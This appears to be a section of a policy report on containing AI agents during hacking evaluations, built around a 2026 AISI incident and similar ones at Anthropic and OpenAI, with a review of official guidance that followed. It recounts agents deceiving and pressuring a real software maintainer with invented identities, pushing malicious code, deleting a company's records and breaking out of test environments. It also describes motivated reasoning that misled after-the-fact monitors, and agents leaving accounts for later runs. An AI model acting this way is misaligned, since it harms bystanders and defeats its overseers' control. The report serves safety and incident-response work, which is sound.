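AISI's test harness, Inspect, runs outside the sandbox. When the model generates a command, Inspect runs it inside the sandbox and returns the output before the model generates its next command. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* presents this as a security measure, since nothing runs inside the sandbox unless Inspect starts it. This separation also keeps the agent's commands away from the software that records and scores them.

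The separation depends on whoever writes the test. AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of Inspect's documentation, explains that a tool call starts in the harness's process but that its work often needs an isolated environment. A programmer who adds a new tool and forgets to send its work to the sandbox would let the agent act outside the sandbox, where the harness runs. AISI also anticipated that an agent might try to attack Inspect from inside the sandbox.

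The sandbox isolates the agent's commands but not the model itself, so it does not protect against malicious code in a downloaded model's files. A laboratory testing a foreign open-weight model still needs the intake checks.

The toolkit offers three ways to build a sandbox. Docker Compose is the easiest to start with and runs the test in containers, which are separate compartments that share the core of one operating system. Kubernetes manages larger and more complicated sets of containers. For high-risk tests, AISI provides Proxmox, which runs virtual machines. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and is generally harder to escape than a container.

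AISI's guidance classifies isolation along three axes:

| Axis | What it restricts | In the July 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Which tools the model can use, and whether it can run code | Agents could run code and download more tools |
| Host | Escape into the machine that runs the sandbox, or damage to it | Virtual machines; no agent tried to break out |
| Network | Contact with external systems, including the internet | Open internet access |

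Strong isolation of one kind doesn't make up for weak isolation of another. A virtual machine helps protect its host computer, but it doesn't protect people whom the model inside can reach over the internet.

When AISI released the toolkit, it worried mainly that agents would damage infrastructure by accident. It let senior staff and technical leads choose the isolation for each case. AISI also helped CAISI adopt the sandbox software for CAISI's own agent tests. CAISI has therefore had good tools available, though this doesn't show which settings it used for any Chinese model.

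### Ten runs out of 122

In July, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges to compare a new range with an existing one. It switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, to measure the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test.

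Nearly all of them came from Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only by invitation, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine Mythos 5 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
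| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of these 19 cases arose from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, and it also contacted other real people directly.

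The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some of the agents' actions had a limited effect outside the test. AISI told GitHub, the code-sharing site where much of this took place, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users involved.

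AISI's security staff discovered the problem on the morning of 28 July, when their general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI responded quickly once alerted, but the behaviour had gone undetected since 25 July.

AISI then searched its older tests for anything similar. iTnews reported that it had scanned around 40,000 past transcripts, containing nearly four million messages.

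### Which safeguards were missing

The most important missing safeguard was a limit on where the agents could connect. AISI had fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the hacking tests, whose agents were the best equipped to harm outsiders. It gave these agents open network access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved.

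No one was watching the runs live, either. The monitoring that detected the agent was meant to protect AISI's systems in general and could raise an alarm only after data had left.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI also hadn't told the models to avoid the internet or refrain from deceiving people. AISI said such instructions hadn't seemed clearly necessary for models whose developers had trained them to behave well.

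In some runs, the agent could not solve the task within the rules because the instructions put the network it needed off limits. Mythos 5 received these faulty instructions in ten runs and tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of them, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). (These are not the ten runs with unsanctioned actions on the internet.) AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But the faulty instructions don't fully explain the incident, since agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

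AISI emphasised that all this happened in "a controlled evaluation". It was controlled in the sense that the public can't get these models in this configuration, but it is hard to call the containment controlled when it took a careful volunteer to stop the worst attempt. AISI itself wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

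### Why ten clean runs prove little

A laboratory might try a new model a few times before a large test, and relax if nothing goes wrong. Suppose AISI had done this with Mythos 5. If each run has a 9 in 43 chance of an unsanctioned action, and the runs are independent, the chance that ten runs all look clean is

(34/43)^10 ≈ 0.096, or about 10%

If a model misbehaves in a fifth of its runs, a ten-run pilot has about a one-in-ten chance of showing no misbehavior. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one run out of 35, so a ten-run pilot of that model would probably show none.

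| Runs in the pilot | Chance that all look clean at 9 in 43 | Chance that all look clean at 1 in 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 87% |
| 10 | 10% | 75% |
| 20 | 1% | 56% |
| 50 | Under 0.01% | 23% |

A laboratory would need 13 runs at the Mythos 5 rate, or 104 at the GPT-5.6 Sol rate, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad run. Even then, it might see only the milder behaviour. The attempt on the software project occurred in one of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, and at that rate a ten-run pilot would have a 79% chance of missing such an attempt.

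With only 43 runs, the true rate of bad runs for Mythos 5 could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, which would put the chance of a clean ten-run pilot between about 30% and 1%. The five other models had no bad runs, but they had only 44 runs in total, or about nine each. A model with nine clean runs could still go wrong more than a quarter of the time.

The runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up. AISI found that later agents used them. Separate sandboxes kept the agents apart on AISI's machines, but they could still communicate through the open internet. Later runs may therefore have been more likely to go wrong than earlier ones, so a pilot, which consists only of early runs, could understate the risk.

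Even a pilot that reveals the problem can cause harm. At the Mythos 5 rate, ten runs on the open internet have a 90% chance of including at least one unsanctioned action, possibly against a real person. It makes more sense to run the pilot in a simulation with no outside connection and to choose the containment for the main test without counting on a clean result.

### The changes AISI made by October

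AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident and promised three changes before it resumed them. On 1 October it announced it had made all three, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the agency that also oversaw Britain's Huawei centre. It had also worked on how it makes decisions about risk.

AISI had committed to building controls into its cyber ranges to limit where agents can connect. Testers must now justify giving an agent internet access, which they previously got by default. Anthropic confirms that open access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests. This change probably helps the most, because it works regardless of how the model behaves. It may also reduce realism less than expected. If agents mainly need the internet to download tools, local copies of those tools would be enough.

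The new real-time monitoring can flag or block actions outside a test's scope. Blocking matters because agents work for long periods without a break. In similar incidents at Anthropic, single runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so an alert left unread until morning could come too late. After the incident, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, also called for "real-time oversight" of AI (UKTN, *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models*, 2026).

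AISI should now design its tests on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task, and should limit in advance what the model could affect. Staff also check that the task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. The second check takes little effort and would have caught the faulty instructions.

The change to risk decisions is harder to judge from outside. AISI kept relying on a decision it had made for weaker models, a mistake that is easy to repeat when new models arrive every few weeks. A sensible rule would make each approval of internet access expire when a more capable model enters the test.

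AISI described this as the first phase of the work. It could resume most of its evaluations, which implies that some were still on hold. It also planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and by late October it was sharing the transcripts with METR. This provides some of the outside scrutiny that CDC got from APHIS after the anthrax accident, although APHIS is a regulator and AISI had to negotiate the scope of METR's review.

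### What the investigations found about the model's reasoning

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour. During the incident, the model wrote in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated characters in the exercise. Both organisations wanted to know whether this was an honest mistake.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the model's behaviour for AISI. When an agent's record of its work grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. They then let the model continue, with another program simulating the results of its commands so that nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they asked the model directly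 whether the attack would harm anyone.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was outside the exercise and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack when it resumed the task, and did so in every sample even with 16 edits. The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

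That last result suggests that clear instructions help a great deal, since the model stopped in the other 22. It also suggests that no laboratory should treat an instruction as a barrier. (The researchers put the instruction in the summary, and one from the user might have worked better.)

The model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. Every invalid argument they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would let the model continue with its task. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, but they did not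 have enough information about Anthropic's training to check.

They also built 100 simulated hacking challenges and tested eight models on them. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it didn't, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it didn't |
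|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

The right-hand column affects how reassuring a low score is. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but mostly because it ran into difficulties or expected to. A more skilled model with the same tendencies might not be stopped so easily. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated.

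*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called its model's behaviour severe. XenoSpectrum reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, and that the newer models did much better. It also reports that recognising the harm early made an attack less likely, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. If so, a monitor has to intervene early.

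Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the newer models' improvement, but AISI cannot rule out that they did better simply because they noticed the test. In 2% of its runs on AISI's simulated challenges, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its behaviour was being tested. The newer Anthropic models raised it much more often.

Anthropic has some evidence for its position. In a September analysis of its own incidents, it reported that more training of this kind reduced biased reasoning on a test kept separate from the training. Anthropic can run such experiments and AISI can't, but Anthropic also sells the newer models, and its own results give reason to be cautious about the size of the improvement. In its re-creation of a faulty hacking challenge, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. In AISI's scenarios,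 the rates were 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The tests differ in many ways, so a containment plan based on the lower rates would depend on the choice of test.

The plan doesn't have to settle this. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected".

Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught an earlier incident involving Mythos 5. Monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed it, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody would get hurt. Its live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A laboratory should therefore check an agent's actions and connections against a written list of what the test allows, and should not excuse an unlisted connection because of the agent's explanation. In December,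 AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

### The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic found four incidents in its own hacking tests in which agents reached real systems, as AISI's agents had. All four occurred in environments built by the same outside partner. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the main difference is that AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, while Anthropic's agents got it through a misconfiguration, despite instructions stating that they had none.

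The consequences were worse than in Britain. Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database. An internal research model broke into other organisations' systems but stopped when it identified them as real. The fourth incident occurred in January 2026, when an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task.

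Anthropic also had trouble finding the incidents. It found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts from tests where it thought an agent might have had internet access. That search was incomplete, and the fourth incident was discovered in August, while staff were gathering records for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Checking from inside each sandbox that outside connections failed would probably have made this search unnecessary. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the isolation had worked as intended.

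It has also changed its account of the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that the internet was part of the simulation. By September it thought that this reasoning was biased, and regretted drawing strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements. Any laboratory that has to explain an accident within days is likely to be tempted to draw similar conclusions.

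OpenAI's incident in July is the closest of the three to an escape. Its agents got out of a test environment and broke into the production systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the breach in August. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) found significant gaps in monitoring and governance, and found that OpenAI had missed warning signs despite evidence of suspicious behaviour.

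| Tester | How agents reached the internet | Main missing safeguard | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Access allowed on purpose | Limits on connections, and live monitoring | Agents targeted real people; no real-world harm found |
| Anthropic | Access left open by mistake | A check that the isolation worked | Agents entered real systems; one deleted a company's records |
| OpenAI | Agents escaped the test environment | A response to early warning signs | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems |

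### Would a Chinese model need the same containment?

The models that misbehaved in these incidents were all American. Their developers had trained them to behave well, and as far as anyone knows, no foreign government had tampered with them. An untrusted foreign model therefore seems to need at least as much containment, but this is an inference, since neither AISI nor Anthropic tested a Chinese model in these investigations.

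Several points support the inference. AISI left out some instructions because it was relying on the developers' training, and a laboratory has less reason to rely on training it knows little about. After the incident, Anthropic exchanged findings with AISI and could search its own training records for a cause. A Chinese developer might not offer such help. A downloaded model also comes without the classifiers that AISI switched off, so the laboratory would have to supply its own.

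The Chinese models tested so far have been less capable. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, and even Kimi K3 completed its practice attack only once in ten attempts. An agent that can't carry out an attack is less dangerous to bystanders, even if it tries.

This is a reasonable argument for easing some precautions with a weak model, but it gives little reason to ease them with current ones. GLM-5.2 roughly matches Opus 4.6 at hacking, and an early version of Opus 4.6 could already break into real systems in January. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, they will match the leading closed models of July 2026 between late November 2026 and late February 2027.

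Capability is also a poor predictor of a model's behavior. Opus 4.8 attacked outsiders in 8% of AISI's simulated challenges and Mythos 5 did so in 60%, while the still newer Opus 5.5 never did. AISI's eight models all came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so its results can't be used to estimate how often a Chinese model would attack outsiders. A government laboratory could estimate this for GLM-5.3 by running it through similar simulated challenges, with no outside connection, before considering any network access for its agents.

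## Official guidance and proposals since the 2026 testing incidents

In autumn 2026, three government agencies published voluntary advice on running AI agents more safely: Britain's AISI on 12 October, the United States' NIST on 16 October, and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, on 12 November. ASD had already issued a statement on OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July (ASD, 2026). None of the three documents was written specifically for foreign models, but two American reports from the same year deal directly with Chinese models.

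### The Australian guidance

ASD's *Securing AI testing environments* is the closest thing to an official containment guide for the kind of test that went wrong in July. It covers tests of how well AI can hack and tests of AI that an organisation may want to use in cyber defence. It focuses on the riskier tests, where an agent can run code or has tools, passwords or network access, or where testers have weakened the model's safeguards. It does not cover agents in everyday use.

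The guidance addresses the senior leaders who authorise these tests and are accountable for them, such as chief information security officers, and ASD lists government among its audiences. It is voluntary, so an Australian agency that tests DeepSeek under an exemption does not have to follow it, although the direction that bans DeepSeek from the agency's systems is mandatory.

ASD sensibly defines a test harness broadly, as the controls, tools, monitoring, workflows and supporting infrastructure around a test. In July, AISI's virtual machines held, but open network access and a lack of live monitoring caused problems. A team that thinks of the harness only as the software that runs and scores the model could easily leave network access and monitoring to somebody else.

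The guidance's stated purpose and list of key actions do not mention foreign models, checks on model files or backdoors. ASD covers some of this elsewhere, including in advice to company boards on foreign control of AI suppliers, according to iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says*. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with partners in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns about unvetted third-party components and corrupted training data. ASD presents the testing guidance as a complement to that document, so anyone testing a Chinese model has to combine the two.

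### A hacking test of a new DeepSeek model

Suppose DeepSeek releases a new open-weight model, and an Australian agency wants to test how well the model can attack a practice network. The table goes through the test in order.

| Step | In the guidance's stated purpose or key actions |
|---|---|
| Get an exemption from the DeepSeek ban | No instruction |
| Have a senior leader approve the test | Yes |
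| Download, check and convert the model's files | No instruction |
| Model the threats | Yes |
| Limit permissions and issue short-lived credentials | Yes |
| Isolate the test environment | Yes |
| Look for backdoors | No instruction |
| Rehearse the emergency shutdown | Yes |
| Run the agent under monitoring and human oversight | Yes |
| Stop the agent and respond to an incident | Yes |
| Work out whether a hidden trigger caused the incident | No instruction |
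| Delete or store any altered weights | No instruction |

Threat modelling means writing down, before the test, how things could go wrong. ASD wants testers to consider how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. In this test, the command line might let the agent damage the machine it runs on, and a password for the practice network might also work on a real one if someone reused it. A connection for downloading tools could also carry data out. Because the agency can't vouch for DeepSeek's training, it should also consider what someone who tampered with the model would want, such as the agency's unpublished test questions.

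The next step is to limit the agent's permissions. It needs to attack the practice machines and save its work, but not to read the scoring program or change the logs. Its passwords and digital keys should expire soon and be easy to cancel. If a one-hour key leaks at a random moment, whoever gets it has 30 minutes on average to use it, while a permanent key works until somebody notices the leak and cancels it.

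Some of Anthropic's agents ran for as long as 34 hours. In a run that long, the harness would have to renew a key that expires every hour 33 times. That takes some engineering, but each renewal is also a chance to check that the agent is still doing its task. ASD and its partners warn that if a system's permissions are checked only when it starts, the approval stays in force after circumstances change, and an attacker can exploit it.

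ASD calls for a controlled environment that contains the agent and reduces unintended access to other systems and networks. For this test, that should mean a practice network that has no route to any real network and holds local copies of the tools the agent needs.

Someone must also have the authority to stop the test. A 34-hour run takes at least three 12-hour shifts, and the operator on duty at 3 a.m. shouldn't have to wake a senior official for permission. The leader who approves the test can specify in advance which events end a run automatically and authorize any operator to end it for other reasons.

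The agency should then rehearse the shutdown with a harmless program in the agent's place and time it. AISI needed about an hour after the alert to stop every run and isolate the machines. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds could issue about 360 in that time.

ASD says operators should be able to isolate systems or stop testing during an incident. Isolating the machines by cutting their network connection protects outsiders and leaves them running, so investigators can examine what is in their memory. Switching everything off is a more certain way to contain the system, but it may destroy that evidence. With a hosted model, the agency could shut down only its own sandbox, and the model would keep running on DeepSeek's servers.

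If the agent tries to contact an address outside the practice network and a filter blocks it, the operator isolates the machines, saves the logs and tells the leader who approved the test. ASD's last key action is to fix weaknesses and use the lessons in later tests. The agency could do all this properly and still miss the cause. If the attempt came from a backdoor, tightening the filter and restarting the test would leave the backdoor in place.

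### Why a prompt is not a barrier

ASD warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards to manage the risk. A prompt can tell an agent to stay inside the practice network, but an attacker can plant a contrary instruction in something the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that the agency therefore wants organisations to put controls in the harness.

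An agent may also ignore an instruction without any outside interference. ASD and its partners write that agents "may even bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives" and may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Their example is an agent that must keep a system running as much as possible and turns off security updates to avoid restarts. Mythos 5 similarly sometimes continued its attack despite an explicit instruction not to.

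Built-in safeguards are an even weaker form of containment in a test, because testers often switch them off. A backdoored model may also refuse dangerous requests reliably until its trigger appears.

### NIST's ten practices

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives more detail on what to do after a failure. CISA helps protect American civilian networks and infrastructure. The government now often writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI. For example, NIST held a workshop on "AI incident management" in May, and by November it was calling it a workshop on SI incidents. The practices therefore apply to today's agents as well as to future systems.

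The document mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. gHale (2026) adds in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that it is meant especially for unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. A government laboratory testing a copy of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed would therefore be part of the intended audience, but the practices are voluntary even for the agencies that wrote them.

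The ten practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The first practice, on technical controls, is the most useful for containment. Under it, organisations should give agents only the access their task requires and, where possible, use an allowlist, which names the permitted network destinations and blocks all others. Any remaining traffic should pass through a monitored gateway. An allowlist is safer than a list of forbidden destinations because nobody can list every address an agent might try.

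The document also recommends using each machine once and then discarding it, and limiting how agents communicate with each other. AISI's agents left messages and accounts for later agents on the open internet, so fresh machines without connection limits would not have been enough in July. Agents should get clear instructions about the task's scope, and testers should find and restrict any way for an agent to keep running after the test.

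One concern is that an agent could copy a model's weights or run the model where nobody is watching. This matters even with an open-weight model, because an unmonitored copy on another machine could still act after staff shut down the test.

NIST, NSA and CISA want organisations to assume that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Organisations should decide in advance how to respond to particular events, enforce those responses automatically, and be able to block or end an agent's activity quickly. They should also attack their own controls before relying on them, using both people and AI systems. The agencies allow AI attackers only where an AI that strayed outside the exercise could not harm critical systems. A laboratory therefore needs a safe place to test its sandbox, such as a machine with no physical connection to anything important.

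Under the second practice, which covers people and planning, organisations should run drills, set up a way for outsiders to report problems, work with independent auditors, and score incidents by severity. The document lists a common severity scale as future work, so for now each laboratory has to create its own.

The remaining practices cover an incident from detection to disclosure. Organisations should monitor for unexpected activity, check that the monitors work, keep evidence, and shut down unwanted activity. They should verify and strengthen containment before restarting any agent. Finally, they should coordinate with the people affected, notify the government, and share information with the public.

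Because CAISI is part of the government, notifying the government would mean little unless CAISI reported to another agency, as the CDC did after its anthrax accident.

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The NIST document does cover outsiders to some extent, through the reporting channel and the practice on affected parties. But the practices are voluntary, so a software maintainer targeted by an agent could not use them to demand an explanation.

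Australia may go further on reporting. After an OpenAI incident affected Services Australia, the agency that pays welfare benefits, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet produced its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. It found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, and recommended that the government consider mandatory AI safety reporting with deadlines. The review covered AI companies, but its reasoning also applies to a state laboratory whose agent reaches someone else's system.

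### Backdoors and the definition of an incident

NIST, NSA and CISA are preparing for "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. These limits count even if nobody wrote them down, and an incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation. If a filter stops an agent's attempt to connect to a forbidden address, that would probably count as a near-miss, which the agencies also want organisations to learn from.

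The NSA (2026) press release describes these incidents a little differently, as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox and gets no further than the laboratory's own server clearly meets the document's definition, but arguably not the press release's. Laboratories should use the broader definition, since a harmless escape is still a useful warning.

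The most important detail for an untrusted model is in a footnote, which counts an action as "uninstructed" only if it came from neither the operator nor an adversary. The document therefore treats the actions of an intentionally backdoored model as instructed, and not as the primary cause of a control incident.

The distinction between a control incident and an attack is clear in theory but hard to apply during an emergency. Suppose an agent running on a Chinese model sends files to an unknown address. This is a control incident if the model took a bad shortcut to finish its task, but an attack if somebody trained it to send files after seeing a trigger. The log could look the same in both cases, and the investigation might never find the trigger. The laboratory should use the same shutdown procedure for both and classify the event later.

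*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) divided incidents into attacks on AI, such as poisoned training data and compromised suppliers, and harm that results from an AI system's use or failure. It proposed separate work on each. The October practices mostly address the second group, but backdoors belong mostly in the first. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed an update to the agency's general guide on cybersecurity incidents as future work.

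The October document does not single out foreign weights. It lists supply chain risk management among the preparations an organisation should already have made and refers readers to existing guidance, which is the closest it comes to addressing file intake. A laboratory that followed those references might well check its model files carefully, but the ten practices do not specifically include this step.

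### AISI's statement to developers

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) is a statement of intent that followed the prime minister's commitment in September to work towards principles and standards for the most capable AI systems. AISI addresses the companies that develop these systems and says explicitly that it isn't trying to impose requirements. It hopes the practices it develops with them could later inform formal technical standards.

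The statement's main point about testing is that risks now appear earlier, "during AI development itself". If agents can reach real systems in an internal test, a company can't wait until release to contain the model. The statement doesn't list foreign weights, file intake or backdoors among its aims. It is advice for companies that build advanced models, whose problems differ from those of a government that has downloaded a model from a company it doesn't trust.

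UK AISI's engineering playbook, an open guide to building a testing laboratory, is more relevant to that government. One of its five parts covers isolation, which UK AISI describes as "matching containment to the risk of the work". This is graded containment, though UK AISI does not call it that. The level of containment depends on the work, as it does in the biosafety manual, as well as on the model.

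AISI's advisory role also reflects its limited powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI can't legally compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. This has hardly mattered for Chinese open-weight models, which AISI can download, but it would if China's best developers stopped publishing their weights.

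### The House report on Chinese models

In a joint report published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party note that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did, foreign laboratories might have to choose between testing a hosted version and not testing at all.

In a seven-month investigation, the committees requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the developer of the Cursor coding tool) and reviewed records of companies' own model evaluations. They found that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. Much of this use is hard to track, since a company can download a model, alter it, rename it and build it into another product.

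In their fifth finding, the one on testing, the committees state that the risks are growing as Chinese models become more capable, while their behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The evidence on hidden behaviour supports this. A delivery company choosing a customer service model would check its accuracy, speed and price, but would have no reason to check whether the model writes worse code when a prompt mentions Tibet. But ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor in an American model for the same reasons.

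The report groups its recommendations under five headings: building an American alternative, knowing what is running, sharing threat information and strengthening defences, punishing the illicit copying of American models, and setting lasting rules with allies. None is about testing, although government tests could supply information for the second and third. The report also has a classified annex. Its recommendations are not binding unless Congress or an agency acts on them.

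The committees make their strongest argument by comparing Chinese AI with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which a House committee warned about in 2012. Small American carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace Chinese equipment. The committees expect models to be harder to remove, because copies spread and are renamed. This is a good reason to test new models early, before companies build on them.

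### An assessment within 72 hours

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the report *Red Lines* in 2026. According to a partial Chinese translation on 虎嗅网, it recommends that the Commerce Department publish a national security risk assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese model's release. The assessment would cover weaknesses such as jailbreaking and agent hijacking. CISA would issue alerts, and a new centre would share information about AI threats. CNAS also wants the United States to coordinate its response with allies.

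Such tests would fill a gap in existing research. CNAS found that the most rigorous research on whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon had left out Chinese systems. One agent study in February 2026 tested only models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Yet DeepSeek-R1, an old model by then, had scored 38.6% on the text questions of a virology test, compared with a human average of 22.6%.

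Attackers also use models before evaluators have fully tested them. The House committees cite public reports that someone used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions within days in September and October 2026. A bank can use an early warning to repair known weaknesses even if the warning contains few details.

CAISI has never published an evaluation of a Chinese model that quickly. These intervals come from dates published by NIST and the developers.

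| Model | Starting point | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Release | Results published | About 35 days |
| GLM-5.2 | Release | Assessment finished | 22 days |
| Kimi K3 | Release | Results published, hacking only | 7 days |
| GLM-5.3 | Announcement | Results published | 34 days |
| GLM-5.3 | Release of the weights, two weeks later | Results published | About 20 days |

Writing and official approval probably took some of this time, and a government could speed those up. The tests and safety checks are harder to shorten. If a laboratory spends 24 of the 72 hours checking, converting and moving the files, and 12 hours reading logs and preparing a statement, it has 36 hours left for testing. If a server can run 12 agents at once and each run takes 12 hours, the laboratory can finish three rounds, or 36 runs.

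If all 36 runs are clean and independent, the 95% upper bound on the model's rate of bad runs is given by

(1 − p)^36 = 0.05, so p ≈ 8%

The laboratory could not rule out a rate of about 3%, like GPT-5.6 Sol's in AISI's July test. More servers would allow more runs, but staff would have more logs to read in the same 12 hours. Extra servers also would not help if the harness had the wrong settings. If a 72-hour deadline had led Japan's AI Safety Institute to publish its mistaken first score for GLM-5.3, the institute would have told the public that China's best hacking model was nearly harmless.

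The deadline is more realistic for the weaknesses that CNAS names. A laboratory can test jailbreaking with fixed questions and hijacking in a simulated office, both without internet access. An assessment could report these results within three days and state that tests of hacking ability and hidden behaviour were unfinished.

It also matters when the 72 hours start. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two weeks before it released the weights. If the clock had started with the announcement, the laboratory would have needed early access to the weights or a hosted version, which could have revealed its test questions to Z.ai. Starting the clock when the weights become available would avoid this and let staff use the time between announcement and release to prepare the sandbox and rehearse the shutdown.

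A rushed laboratory will be tempted to skip file checks, because a clean file looks the same whether or not anyone has checked it. Government staff could then load an unchecked file on the day of its release, before many outsiders have had time to find problems. The checks should therefore have a fixed place in the schedule, and the laboratory should publish late if they take longer than planned.

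### Safety or industrial rivalry?

Chinese critics see proposals like these as a way to hold back a competitor. The magazine 文化纵横 published a Chinese translation of *Red Lines* with an introduction advising readers to approach the report critically. The magazine argues that American hawks dislike China's rising productivity and the competition American companies face from Chinese AI, and that they use claims about security threats to lobby for action against China. It also argues that the United States has used the world's dependence on its technology as a weapon, for example by restricting Russia's access to some American software after the invasion of Ukraine.

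These critics can point to much in the House report. Its first set of recommendations is about building an American alternative, and one of its findings is that the United States lacks a competitively priced open-weight model. A committee that wants American companies to win this market has an interest in alarming results about Chinese products, as do the American developers it consulted.

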